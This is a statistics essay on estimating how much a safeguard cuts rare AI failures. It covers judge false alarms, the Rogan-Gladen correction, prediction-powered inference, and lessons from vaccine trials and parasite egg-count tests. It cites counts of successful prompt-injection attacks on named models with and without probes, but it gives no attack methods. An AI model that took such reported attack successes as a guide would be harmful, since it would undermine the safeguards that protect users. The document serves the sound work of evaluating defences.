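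Before combining benchmarks, an evaluator can check whether their ratios differ by more than chance would explain. In the invented example, the two log ratios are 1.39 apart with a standard error of 0.87, or 1.6 standard errors, so the safeguard may have halved failures on both benchmarks, with the worse result on the second due to chance. With ten times as many trials and the same rates, the gap would be five standard errors. The safeguard would clearly help on one kind of prompt and do harm on the other, and a single percentage would hide the harm.

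## Grading errors when true failures are rare

Every interval so far was calculated as if the judge had graded each trial correctly. When failures are rare, a judge that is right 99% of the time can still hide most of a safeguard's effect, because its false alarms may outnumber the true failures.

A judge's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a trial that truly failed. Its specificity is the probability that it passes a trial that did not fail, and one minus the specificity is its false-alarm rate, f. *Who Judges the Judges?*, a 2026 benchmark of Chinese safety questions, reports both kinds of error for the judges it tests. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags a share of trials equal to

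observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p

Suppose a safeguard cuts the true failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, a 90% reduction, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. With 10,000 trials per condition, the expected counts are:

| | Baseline | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 100 | 10 |
| True failures that the judge flags | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 99 | 100 |
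| All flagged trials | 189 | 109 |
| Observed failure rate | 1.89% | 1.09% |

The safeguard removed 90% of the true failures, but the observed reduction is only 42% because the safeguard had no effect on the false alarms, which keep both observed rates at about 1% or above. Even a perfect safeguard would appear to cut failures by only 47%.

Subtracting one observed rate from the other cancels the first f in the formula, which leads to

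observed reduction = true reduction × (s − f)p₀ / [f + (s − f)p₀]

The last factor depends only on the judge and the baseline rate, and is 0.47 in this example. The observed reduction would be 81% if the judge's specificity were 99.9% instead of 99%, and 13% if it were 95%.

Low sensitivity distorts the estimated reduction much less. If there are no false alarms and the judge is equally sensitive in both conditions, the observed rates are s × p₀ and s × p₁, so s cancels and the ratio is correct. The only drawback is that the evaluator has fewer failures to count. In the example, a strict judge that misses 40% of failures but has a specificity of 99.9% would give a reduction of 77%, much closer to the truth than the 42% from the more sensitive judge.

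A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would add about three false successes to each of the Opus 5 counts from the computer-use test. Subtracting three from each would change the counts from 15 and 7 to 12 and 4 and raise the reduction from 53% to 67%.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues warn that choosing among many responses can amplify these errors and advise validating the whole selection procedure. If a scenario counts as broken when the judge flags any of 200 attempts, a 0.1% chance of an independent false alarm on each attempt would cause 18% of secure scenarios to be wrongly marked as broken.

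### False cases in vaccine studies

Vaccine efficacy is also one minus a risk ratio, and epidemiologists have long studied this bias. *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* points out that published efficacy figures implicitly assume a perfect diagnostic test. Hansen (2024), in *Bias in vaccine effectiveness studies of clinically severe outcomes*, shows that counting hospital admissions or deaths that the infection did not cause makes a vaccine look less effective than it is. The bias is largest for highly protective vaccines because, in the formula above, a factor of 0.47 takes 48 percentage points off a true reduction of 90% but only 11 points off one of 20%.

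Under a broad case definition, false cases can far outnumber true ones. CTSpedia's *Example of Misclassification Bias* describes a randomized trial of a whooping cough vaccine in more than 2,600 adults and adolescents. One outcome was any cough lasting at least five days, and the trial recorded 2,672 such coughs. If whooping cough caused 5% of them, a vaccine that prevented 90% of whooping cough would prevent only 4.5% of the coughs.

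The bias is smaller when the disease is common. *Malaria vaccine efficacy* considers a vaccine with a true efficacy of 80% when 5% of unvaccinated people fall ill. If sensitivity is 90%, the formula gives an apparent efficacy of 65% when specificity is 99% and 37% when specificity is 95%.

Simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* confirm that false cases bias the odds ratio more than missed ones. With perfect specificity and equal sensitivity in both groups, the odds ratio was only 1% to 3% too high. When specificity was 99%, it was 8% to 38% too high, which made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

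*Mitigation of biases in estimating hazard ratios* simulated influenza studies that recorded only 4% of infections and no false cases. Estimated effectiveness was 46% when the true value was 50%, and 89% when it was 90%. Even a small bias can make a confidence interval unreliable if the study is large enough. When the true effectiveness was 30%, the uncorrected estimate averaged 27%. Its 95% interval contained the true value 95% of the time in a cohort of 50,000 people, but only 57% of the time in a cohort of one million, where the interval was too narrow to make up for the three-point error.

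### A judge that treats the two systems differently

If the judge makes errors at the same rates in both conditions, false alarms pull the observed reduction toward zero, so the uncorrected figure understates the safeguard's benefit, apart from sampling error. The uncorrected figure can overstate the benefit if the error rates differ.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1% in both conditions, so the safeguard does nothing. The judge again has a sensitivity of 90%, but its false-alarm rate is 1% on the baseline's responses and 0.2% on the treated system's, perhaps because the treated system refuses in plainer language. The observed rates are 1.89% and 1.10%, a reduction of 42%. The observed reduction was almost the same for the safeguard that removed 90% of failures, so the observed rates alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

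Grading errors can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the safeguard cuts true failures from 1% to 0.1%, but the new system's cautious discussions of dangerous topics raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%. The observed failure rate then increases by 10%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. The language models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged whether they were correct. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 when checked against the known answers, but by the judge's scores it was 12.7 points less accurate (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3).

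Fiedler measures a judge's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. A low J or a large difference is a useful warning, but a high J does not ensure an accurate estimate of the reduction when failures are rare. The judge in the first example has a J of 0.89 in both conditions, yet a true reduction of 90% appears as 42% under its grading.

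### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If an evaluator knows the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true failure rate. Rogan and Gladen published the result in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

For a risk ratio, the denominator s − f cancels if the judge has the same error rates in both conditions. With q₀ and q₁ as the observed baseline and treated rates,

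corrected risk ratio = (q₁ − f) / (q₀ − f)

In the example, this ratio is (1.089% − 1%) / (1.89% − 1%), or 0.1, which recovers the true reduction of 90%. Sensitivity does not appear in it, so the evaluator only has to measure the false alarm rate.

The correction removes the bias but brings back the problem of a small denominator. The baseline rate falls from 1.89% to 0.89%, and the treated rate falls from 1.09% to 0.09%. The treated rate is now highly sensitive to the estimate of the false-alarm rate, f. An estimate of 0.9% instead of 1% would give a corrected reduction of 81%. An estimate of 1.1% would make the treated rate negative and the reduction 101%.

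The same sensitivity affects tests of a fixed safety threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judge's observed failure rate. In the example, a limit of 0.1% becomes 1.089%. If the judge's actual false-alarm rate were 1.1%, even a system that never failed would have an expected observed failure rate above the 1.089% limit.

To estimate f, people label a calibration sample of trials that the judge has also graded. *Using validation sets for outcomes and exposure to infection* describes the same approach for influenza vaccines, where laboratory confirmation is too expensive to use on everyone. The uncertainty of this sample has to go into the interval for the reduction, and Fieller's method can include it. For a candidate risk ratio r, the difference to test is

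(q₁ − f) − r(q₀ − f) = q₁ − r·q₀ − (1 − r)f

Its variance is the variance of q₁, plus r² times the variance of q₀, plus (1 − r)² times the variance of the estimated f. The method works here because the flagged counts are large enough for a normal approximation, even though the corrected rates are near zero. The table applies it to the example, with 10,000 trials per condition and a false-alarm rate of 1% in every calibration sample. The first two rows use the log method instead.

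| Grading | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|
| A perfect judge, 100 and 10 failures | 81% to 95% |
| The imperfect judge, uncorrected, 189 and 109 flags | 27% to 54% |
| Corrected, false-alarm rate known exactly | 65% to 100% |
| Corrected, rate estimated from 10,000 non-failures | 61% to 100% |
| Corrected, rate estimated from 1,000 non-failures | 47% to 100% |

The uncorrected interval is narrow and far from the true 90% reduction. The corrected intervals include the true value, but even with 10,000 calibration labels they are much wider than the interval from a perfect judge.

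The malaria vaccine simulations in *Power and sample size considerations for test-negative design with bias correction* show the same trade-off. With a test of 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, uncorrected estimates of vaccine effectiveness were consistently too low. Correcting them removed the bias but made them more variable. The correction did not make an effect noticeably easier to detect, because it cannot recover information lost through the test's errors.

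Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to language-model judges. If people label m₀ non-failures and m₁ failures, the variance of one corrected rate is about

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

At a failure rate of 1%, the false-alarm term has a weight of 0.98 and the sensitivity term has a weight of 0.0001. Most of the labels should therefore go to non-failures. In the example's baseline condition, this means about 33 labeled non-failures for every labeled failure.

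Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration labels, repeating each setting 10,000 times. The judge correctly identified 90% of good responses and 70% of bad ones. Intervals from its raw scores had close to zero coverage at most true rates, while the corrected intervals stayed near 95%. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers, coverage was 95% to 99% for six models. But those intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and the lowest nonzero rate in the main simulation was 5%. The results therefore support the method for common outcomes but provide little evidence about failure rates well below 1%.

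The correction also depends on the judge having the same error rates as in the calibration sample. In Fiedler's biology comparison, using one calibration for both models made the error worse. The corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points, although Gemma was actually ahead. Calibrating the judge separately for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, which avoids a false conclusion but is too wide to be useful.

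### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. People label a random sample of trials, and the judge grades all of them. The estimated failure rate is

h + λ × (judge's rate on all trials − judge's rate on the labeled sample)

where h is the failure rate that people found in the labeled sample. If that sample happened to contain unusually few flagged trials, the second term raises the estimate to compensate. The original method sets λ to 1, and a later version called PPI++ chooses it to minimize the variance. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth gets a λ near zero, so the estimate falls back on the human labels.

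*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested corrections of this kind in simulations and found that they kept the false-positive rate close to the intended 5%. In one setting with binary scores, uncorrected tests had a false-positive rate of about 37%, even though Cohen's kappa between the judge and people was 0.81, which researchers often call "almost perfect" agreement.

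The gain in precision depends on c, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With h₀ human labels out of n trials, the effective number of labels is

h₀ / [1 − c × (1 − h₀/n)]

Arawjo recommends a c of at least 0.4 and considers a judge not worth using below 0.2. For binary verdicts, a formula in Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, gives c from the error rates and the true failure rate:

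c = (s − f)² × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)]

In the example, the judge's c is 0.42 at baseline and 0.07 with the safeguard. The judge is equally accurate in both conditions and agrees with people on about 99% of trials in each. But when true failures are rare, most of its flags are false alarms, so they carry little information. If people label 1,000 of 10,000 trials, the judge adds the equivalent of about 610 labels at baseline and only 71 with the safeguard.

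A random sample of 1,000 trials with the safeguard would contain one true failure on average, so even a valid estimate of the failure rate with the safeguard would be very imprecise. Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels per condition, but at a failure rate of 1%, a sample of 30 has no failures 74% of the time. If the judge agrees with all 30 human labels, the method treats the judge as perfectly accurate, even though 30 correctly graded non-failures would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 10%. Arawjo suggests adding one artificial false alarm and one artificial miss to the labels in that case.

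Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference is biased if the labeled sample has a different failure rate from the trials being estimated. A percent reduction compares two conditions whose failure rates are expected to differ, so labels from one condition cannot simply be reused for the other. In the example, applying the baseline's average grading error to the treated condition gives a failure rate of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, and a reduction of 80%. Labeling trials from both conditions avoids this bias. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 still excluded the true value.

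Shen and colleagues instead estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range supported by the human labels. This adds a small bias but reduces noise. On a dataset of unsafe responses, it lowered the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods, and by more than 30% in a version that grouped responses by the judge's confidence. They also show that when failures are rare, mistakes about the false-alarm rate cause most of the bias. At a failure rate of 1%, such a mistake adds 99 times as much bias as an equally large mistake about sensitivity.

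When failures are rare, human labels may be more useful for estimating the failure rate directly than for calibrating a judge. Lee and colleagues compared these two uses for a fixed number of labels, assuming the judge's verdicts were free and unlimited. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 99%, calibrating it gives a more precise estimate only when the true failure rate is between about 1% and 99%. At a true rate of 0.1%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 99.9% for calibration to be more precise.

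### Reviewing every flagged trial

When failures are rare, people can often check everything the judge flags. In the example, the judge flags 298 of 20,000 trials. If the reviewers are always right, they remove the false alarms and confirm 90 baseline failures and 9 treated ones, a reduction of 90% with a 95% interval from 80% to 95%. This interval is much better than the one from the Rogan-Gladen correction with 10,000 calibration labels.

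Human review also affects how strict the judge's threshold should be. OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that are truly unsafe, and recall, or sensitivity. It accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. In the example, precision is 48% at baseline and 8% with the safeguard. An evaluator who reports the judge's verdicts directly should therefore set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, but one who has people review every flag can set a looser threshold to catch more failures, though this means more reviews.

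The reviewers also have to be accurate. If they wrongly confirmed a tenth of the false alarms, the counts would be about 100 and 19, and the reduction would fall to 81%. OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed with each other, so errors of this size are plausible when the criterion requires judgment. Hiding which system produced each response would at least prevent reviewers from favoring one system.

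Reviewing only the responses that the judge flagged cannot reveal failures it missed. These missed failures do not affect the ratio of failure rates if the judge misses the same share in both conditions, but a safeguard might make the remaining failures subtler and harder to catch. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% in both conditions, and the judge catches 90% of baseline failures but only 45% of treated ones. The confirmed failure rates would be 0.9% and 0.45%, an apparent 50% reduction caused entirely by the judge missing more failures in the treated condition.

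An evaluator can check for missed failures by having people grade a random sample of unflagged trials in each condition. Standard prediction-powered inference requires labels from a random sample of all trials, so reviewing only flagged trials does not meet its assumptions. In the example, the treated condition has 9,891 unflagged trials, one of which is a failure, and a random sample of 1,000 of them would include that failure only about 10% of the time.

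By the rule of three, a sample of 1,000 unflagged trials with no failures puts the failure rate among all unflagged trials below about 0.3%, which allows up to 30 missed failures. The treated condition would then have at most 39 failures against at least 90 at baseline, a reduction of at least 57% in these trials. A single failure in the sample would represent about ten among all the unflagged trials and raise the estimated treated count from 9 to 19.

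## How clinical trials estimate and report relative reductions

Vaccine efficacy is the percent reduction in disease compared with a placebo group. The baseline rate is often low because most trial participants never catch the disease, so vaccine trials are the closest medical parallel to testing a safeguard against rare failures.

In the 2020 trial of BNT162b2, the COVID-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, 162 of the 17,511 people at risk in the placebo group fell ill, or 0.93%. In one of Anthropic's prompt injection tests, attacks on Sonnet 5 without safeguards also succeeded 0.93% of the time, but that rate came from only 12 successes.

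### Running a trial until enough people fall ill

Many vaccine trials are event-driven, which means the researchers decide in advance how many cases they need before they analyze the results. They randomly assign participants to the vaccine or a placebo and follow both groups until they reach that number.

An event-driven trial controls precision directly, because the standard error of the log ratio depends on the number of cases and how they split between the groups. If infections are half as common as expected, the trial takes longer or needs more participants, but the result is about as precise as planned. In contrast, an AI evaluator who fixes the number of attempts does not control how many failures occur. An event-driven trial also cannot end with no cases in either group, which is the only result consistent with every ratio.

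The final analysis of BNT162b2 had 170 cases, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The groups had almost equal follow-up, 2,214 and 2,222 person-years, so the risk ratio is close to 8/162, or 0.05, and the efficacy is 95%. More than 99.5% of the 36,523 people analyzed did not fall ill, and they affect the ratio only through the relative size of the two groups.

Pfizer and BioNTech used a Bayesian version of the exact method based on the total number of failures. As in that method, θ is the probability that a given case comes from the treated group, which here is the vaccinated group. Their prior for θ was Beta(0.700102, 1). The first parameter gives the prior a mean of 0.4118, which is the value of θ for a vaccine with 30% efficacy. The companies aimed to show that efficacy was above 30%.

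The prior is weak, with the same influence as 0.7 of a case in the vaccine group and one case in the placebo group. Before any data, it gives a 54% probability that efficacy is above 30%, and its 95% interval for efficacy runs from about −2,600% to 99.5%. Adding the observed cases gives a Beta(8.700102, 163) posterior. After a small adjustment for follow-up time, the 95% credible interval for efficacy is 90.3% to 97.6%. The Clopper–Pearson method gives 90.0% to 97.9% for the same cases.

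For the trial to succeed, the posterior probability that efficacy was above 30% had to exceed 98.6%. The cutoff would normally be 97.5%, but the researchers had also planned an interim analysis, and each extra look at the data is another chance to pass by luck. The posterior probability was above 99.99%.

### Small counts in the same trial

The trial also had outcomes and subgroups with very few cases:

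| Cases counted | Vaccine group | Placebo group | Efficacy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 8 | 162 | 95% | 90.0% to 97.9% |
| Between the first and second doses | 39 | 82 | 52% | 29.5% to 68.4% |
| Severe cases after the first dose | 1 | 9 | 89% | 20% to 99.7% |
| Participants in Brazil | 1 | 8 | 88% | 8.1% to 99.7% |
| Black participants | 0 | 7 | 100% | 31.2% to 100% |
| Participants aged 75 and over | 0 | 5 | 100% | −13.1% to 100% |

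The trial's researchers published all of these intervals except the one for severe cases, which was calculated with the exact conditional method. The comparison of severe cases included more than 42,000 people but only ten cases, so the results are consistent with the vaccine preventing anywhere from a fifth of severe disease to almost all of it. The two groups with an estimated efficacy of 100% have some of the weakest evidence in the table. For people aged 75 and over, the interval includes a small increase in risk.

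Reviewers sometimes get such intervals wrong. *Efficacy and safety of four COVID-19 vaccines in preventing SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a rapid review, reports an upper limit of 1.81 for the risk ratio from the same 1 and 9 severe cases, which would allow an 81% increase. The correct upper limit is 0.80 with the exact method and 0.88 with the log method, so both exclude an increase. The review cites the interval's width as a reason for downgrading the evidence, so the mistake probably affected its rating.

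The review also shows that the usual correction of adding 0.5 to each count can make the upper limit for the risk ratio too high, which understates the evidence of a reduction, or too low, which overstates it. In the trial of Moderna's vaccine, the placebo group had 30 severe cases and the vaccine group had none. The review's upper limit of 0.27 matches this correction and is about twice the exact limit of 0.13. In AstraZeneca's trial, the placebo group had one severe case and the vaccine group had none. The review gives an upper limit of 7.98, far below the exact limit of about 38.

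### The US criterion for COVID-19 vaccines

In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a numerical standard for COVID-19 vaccines. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* noted that specifying an efficacy rate for approval appeared to set a precedent. Fink (2020), in *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*, a presentation to the agency's advisory committee, gives the standard in two parts:

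- The estimated efficacy should be at least 50%.
- The lower limit of the confidence interval, adjusted for multiple analyses, should be above 30%.

If the only requirement were an estimated efficacy of at least 50%, a less effective vaccine could too easily pass by luck. Suppose a vaccine's true efficacy is 30% and the trial has only 22 cases, the same as the number of successful attacks on Opus 5 with and without probes combined. The estimate would be 50% or more about 25% of the time. If ten such vaccines were tested in trials of that size, the chance that at least one would pass is about 95%. Also requiring the lower limit of an exact confidence interval to be above 30% cuts that chance to 19%.

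Fink warns that approving a weak vaccine could give people a false sense of security, lead them to take fewer precautions, and interfere with the development of better vaccines. The weak vaccine could also become the standard regulators use to judge later vaccines, each of which might be slightly worse than the one before. Fink adds that without strict criteria, the risk of deploying a weak vaccine grows with the number of candidates in trials.

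The lower limit matters most when there are few cases. The table shows the smallest observed reduction that would meet both parts of the standard, using exact 95% intervals for equal groups and ignoring any adjustment for interim analyses:

| Total cases | Split needed, placebo to vaccine | Observed efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 to 0 | 100% |
| 22 | 18 to 4 | 78% |
| 50 | 37 to 13 | 65% |
| 170 | 114 to 56 | 51% |

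At around 170 cases, the two parts of the standard are about equally strict. With fewer cases, a trial needs a larger observed effect to meet the requirement on the lower limit. The fall from 15 to 7 successful attacks on Opus 5 is an estimated reduction of 53%, which passes the first part, but its exact lower limit is −22%. Even BNT162b2's result between doses, with 121 cases and an estimate of 52%, would have failed because its lower limit was 29.5%.

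A vaccine with a wide confidence interval can still be approved if the lower limit is high enough. According to Morrison Foerster, a law firm, the FDA approved the Ebola vaccine Ervebo in 2019 with an estimated efficacy of 100% and an interval of 63.5% to 100%. That interval is nearly the same as the exact interval for Sonnet 5's fall from 12 successful attacks to none.

The FDA also recommended at least five severe cases in the placebo group before an emergency authorization, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The agency might accept fewer if overall efficacy was exceptionally high and no vaccinated person had a severe case. With five severe cases in the placebo group and none in the vaccine group, the exact confidence interval for efficacy runs from −9% to 100%. That result would not prove that the vaccine prevents severe disease, but it would be some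 evidence that vaccination does not make the disease worse.

FDA has since dropped the fixed thresholds. Its nonbinding guidance, *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2023), recommends only that the estimate and the lower limit be "appropriately justified". It also recommends that any interim analysis designed to detect efficacy early use the same success criterion as the final analysis.

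### Relative and absolute effects

CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomized trials, recommends giving both relative and absolute effects, with confidence intervals, for yes-or-no outcomes. Its 2025 revision keeps both measures on the checklist.

Trials of the BNT162b2 vaccine in two age groups show why readers need both the percent reduction and the absolute reduction. In the main trial, vaccination prevented 95% of cases, or about 9 per 1,000 people. *Effectiveness of the BNT162b2 vaccine in preventing morbidity and mortality*, a review of studies in children aged 5 to 11, describes a trial with 3 cases among 1,514 vaccinated children and 16 among 747 who received a placebo. Efficacy was 91%, with an interval of 68% to 97%, and the vaccine prevented 19 cases per 1,000 children. The percent reduction was smaller than in the main trial, but the absolute reduction was about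 twice as large because a larger share of the placebo group caught the disease.

The same review calls the children's result a "small reduction" in infections. That wording is reasonable for a fall from 2.1% to 0.2%, though it would sound wrong to someone who saw only the 91%.

### How trials report their intervals in practice

Medical journals have better reporting rules than AI developers, but trial researchers often don't say how they calculated a confidence interval. *Estimating relative risks and risk differences in randomised controlled trials* (Thompson, Watson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 308 trials published between 2018 and early 2023 in four leading medical journals. All had a yes-or-no primary outcome and reported a risk ratio or a risk difference (the absolute reduction).

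Of these trials, 95 reported a risk ratio without adjusting for participants' characteristics. Almost all gave an interval, but in 65 the reviewers couldn't tell which method had produced it. For unadjusted risk differences, the method was unclear in 139 of 194 trials. Some researchers named only a test such as Fisher's exact test, which gives a p-value but doesn't by itself determine how to calculate the interval.

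Thompson and colleagues chose these journals because they expected them to follow CONSORT more closely than others, so reporting in other journals may well be worse. They excluded vaccine and drug safety trials, so their results do not cover the kinds of trials where events are rarest.

When a trial report doesn't say which method produced its confidence interval, it matters little if both groups have many events, because a reader can recalculate the interval from the counts and get nearly the same answer. Bai, Komorowski and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods*, measured how often the choice of method changes a trial's conclusion. They studied non-inferiority trials of antibiotics, which test whether a new treatment is no worse than the existing one by more than a set margin, commonly 10 percentage points. A trial shows non-inferiority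 if the confidence interval for the difference in success rates excludes any loss larger than the margin.

The researchers recalculated 224 comparisons with five methods. All five methods led to the same conclusion in 211 of the 216 comparisons that had a stated margin. In the other five comparisons, the Wald method (a simple normal approximation) showed non-inferiority, while the Miettinen–Nurminen score method and Newcombe's method did not. The original trial publications gave no method for 134 of the 224 comparisons. When they did name one, it was most often the Wald method.

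The disagreements were concentrated in small trials with few treatment failures. In 18 comparisons with at most 100 patients per group and success rates above 90%, the results were:

| Method | Comparisons that showed non-inferiority, of 18 |
|---|---|
| Wald | 17 |
| Agresti–Caffo, which adds one success and one failure to each group | 16 |
| Score method with skewness correction | 15 |
| Miettinen–Nurminen score method | 14 |
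| Newcombe | 14 |

The Wald and Miettinen–Nurminen methods disagreed in three of these 18 comparisons, but in only two of the other 198. Bai and colleagues studied absolute differences, so their percentages do not apply directly to risk ratios. But the pattern matches the earlier calculations for ratios, in which only the simple normal approximation showed a benefit when failures fell from 15 to 7. The overall agreement of 98% would falsely reassure an AI developer whose baseline failure rate is below 1%.

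### Combining trials with rare events

When individual trials have too few events, researchers combine them in a meta-analysis. *Tozinameran (Pfizer, BioNTech) and Elasomeran (Moderna) Efficacy in COVID-19* pools four papers on the two mRNA vaccines with the Mantel-Haenszel method. The pooled risk ratio is 0.08, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.09, so the vaccines cut cases by about 92%. With this many cases, most pooling methods would give similar estimates.

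When events are rarer, statisticians often use the Peto method, which they developed for combining trials. Like the Mantel-Haenszel method, it usually needs no added constant when one group has no events. For each trial, the Peto method takes the observed number of events in the treated group, O, and subtracts the number expected if the treatment had no effect, E. It then adds these differences across trials and divides by the sum of their variances, V:

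ln(odds ratio) ≈ Σ(O − E) / ΣV

In a single trial with equal groups and rare events, E is half the total number of events and V is a quarter of it. The formula becomes

ln(odds ratio) ≈ 2(x₁ − x₀) / (x₁ + x₀)

This method works well for small effects but fails for the large reductions that AI developers hope to report. When the groups are the same size and the treated group has no events, the right side equals −2 however many events the baseline had. The odds ratio is then e⁻², or 0.135, so the estimated reduction can never exceed 86%.

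| Events, baseline to treated | Reduction from the counts | Reduction with the Peto method |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 7 | 53% | 52% |
| 162 to 8 | 95% | 84% |
| 12 to 0 | 100% | 86% |

For BNT162b2's 162 and 8 cases, the Peto method gives a 95% interval of 78% to 88%, which excludes the observed 95% efficacy. The method approximates a curve with a straight line, which is accurate only near a ratio of 1. It is better suited to drug side effects, where researchers usually expect modest differences, than to a vaccine or safeguard that may prevent nearly every event.

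Statisticians also disagree about whether pooled ratios should include trials with no events in either group. The Mantel-Haenszel and Peto methods give these trials no weight, because the trials add zero to every sum that determines the estimate. *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* argues for including them. Researchers already count such trials when they pool absolute differences, so a pooled ratio that omits them describes a different set of patients than the pooled difference does.

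The argument for leaving out trials with no events in either arm is that such a trial is compatible with every risk ratio unless something else is known about the baseline rate. Adding 0.5 to each count still gives the trial an estimated ratio of 1, which moves the pooled result toward no effect.

The Opus 5 results show how large that shift can be. Suppose all the attacker's successes, with and without the probes, came from one of the 14 scenarios. The reduction in that scenario alone is 53%, with an interval of −12% to 81%. If an evaluator adds 0.5 to the counts in the 13 empty scenarios and pools all 14 by inverse variance, the reduction falls to 37%, with an interval of −25% to 68%. The interval is 22% narrower on the log scale, even though the added scenarios contain no successes. With a hundred more empty scenarios, the pooled reduction would fall to 11%.

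Leaving out the empty scenarios is therefore safer when estimating a percent reduction, unless the evaluator has a justified model that links their baseline rates to those of the other scenarios. An estimate of the absolute reduction has to include the empty scenarios. The probes prevented eight successes in 2,800 attempts across all 14 scenarios, a reduction of 0.29 percentage points. Counting only the 200 attempts in the vulnerable scenario would give 4 points, which would greatly exaggerate the benefit in a typical scenario.

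### A minimum count before treatment

Veterinary parasitologists also estimate percent reductions from counts, and they have a rule for how many events the baseline needs. In the faecal egg count reduction test, they count worm eggs in animals' dung to check whether a deworming drug still works. *Confounding factors affecting faecal egg count reduction* explains that they typically diagnose drug resistance if the count falls by less than 95%.

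*In vivo efficacy of macrocyclic lactones on goat farms* applies guidelines from the World Association for the Advancement of Veterinary Parasitology. It classifies a drug's efficacy as normal if the estimated reduction is at least 95% and the lower confidence limit is at least 90%, doubtful if only one of these conditions holds, and reduced if neither does. Like the FDA's 2020 standard, this one combines an estimate with a lower limit, but it adds a middle category for inconclusive results.

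The association's original guideline set a minimum average of 150 eggs per gram before treatment. *Anthelmintic resistance in sheep nematodes in Australia*, published in 2026, still uses that minimum for its control groups. But technicians examine only a small part of each sample, and in the Australian tests each egg they saw represented 60. If that means 60 eggs per gram, an average of 150 is only two or three eggs seen per sheep, or about 25 in a group of ten.

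Twenty-five eggs are too few to show that a drug works by this standard. Even if technicians saw no eggs after treatment, the exact lower limit would be 84%, assuming the eggs are independent. In practice, a few animals often carry most of the worms, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The revised guideline has a stricter minimum. *Characterising anthelmintic resistance to benzimidazoles and macrocyclic lactones in gastrointestinal nematodes* applied it to dairy cattle in 2026, requiring an average of at least 40 eggs per animal before treatment for a reliable test. Its counting technique treats each egg seen as one egg per gram, so 40 is close to the number of eggs observed per animal. Ten animals would provide 400 eggs, and a fall to 20 would be a 95% reduction with a lower limit of about 92%, again assuming independence.

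A minimum rate guarantees precision only if the sample is also large enough. Chen and colleagues' rule for safety benchmarks has the same weakness as the 150-egg minimum, because a small benchmark can satisfy the rule with three failures.

The Australian study used another rule that would be risky in a safety evaluation. If technicians found only one egg in a group of sheep, the researchers counted the group as having none, because the egg might have come from another group's sample. Contamination does cause false positives, but the rule can turn a real 96% reduction, from 25 eggs to one, into 100%. An AI evaluator who suspects a false alarm can usually reread the transcript instead of automatically discarding the failure.

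### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Pfizer and BioNTech needed 152 trial sites and more than 43,000 volunteers to collect 170 cases. AI evaluators can usually run more attempts at far lower cost, so they have less excuse for reporting a percentage based on a handful of failures. They can also retest the baseline later if the old model is still available, whereas vaccine researchers often cannot keep a placebo group, because withholding an effective vaccine becomes hard to justify once regulators approve it.

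When attempts are cheap, it is also easier to keep testing until the result looks good. Pfizer and BioNTech raised their threshold for success to account for an interim analysis. An AI evaluator might check the results after every few hundred attempts, stop when the reduction looks large, and report an ordinary 95% interval. No regulator requires a correction for these repeated checks, and readers usually can't tell they happened.

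Each person in a vaccine trial can be in only one group, so researchers use random assignment to make the groups similar. An AI evaluator can give both systems the same prompts, which removes differences in difficulty and can narrow the interval. But participants in a large trial are much closer to independent than repeated attempts at one scenario. The 162 placebo cases in the BNT162b2 trial were all different people, while all 15 successes against Opus 5 came from a single scenario.

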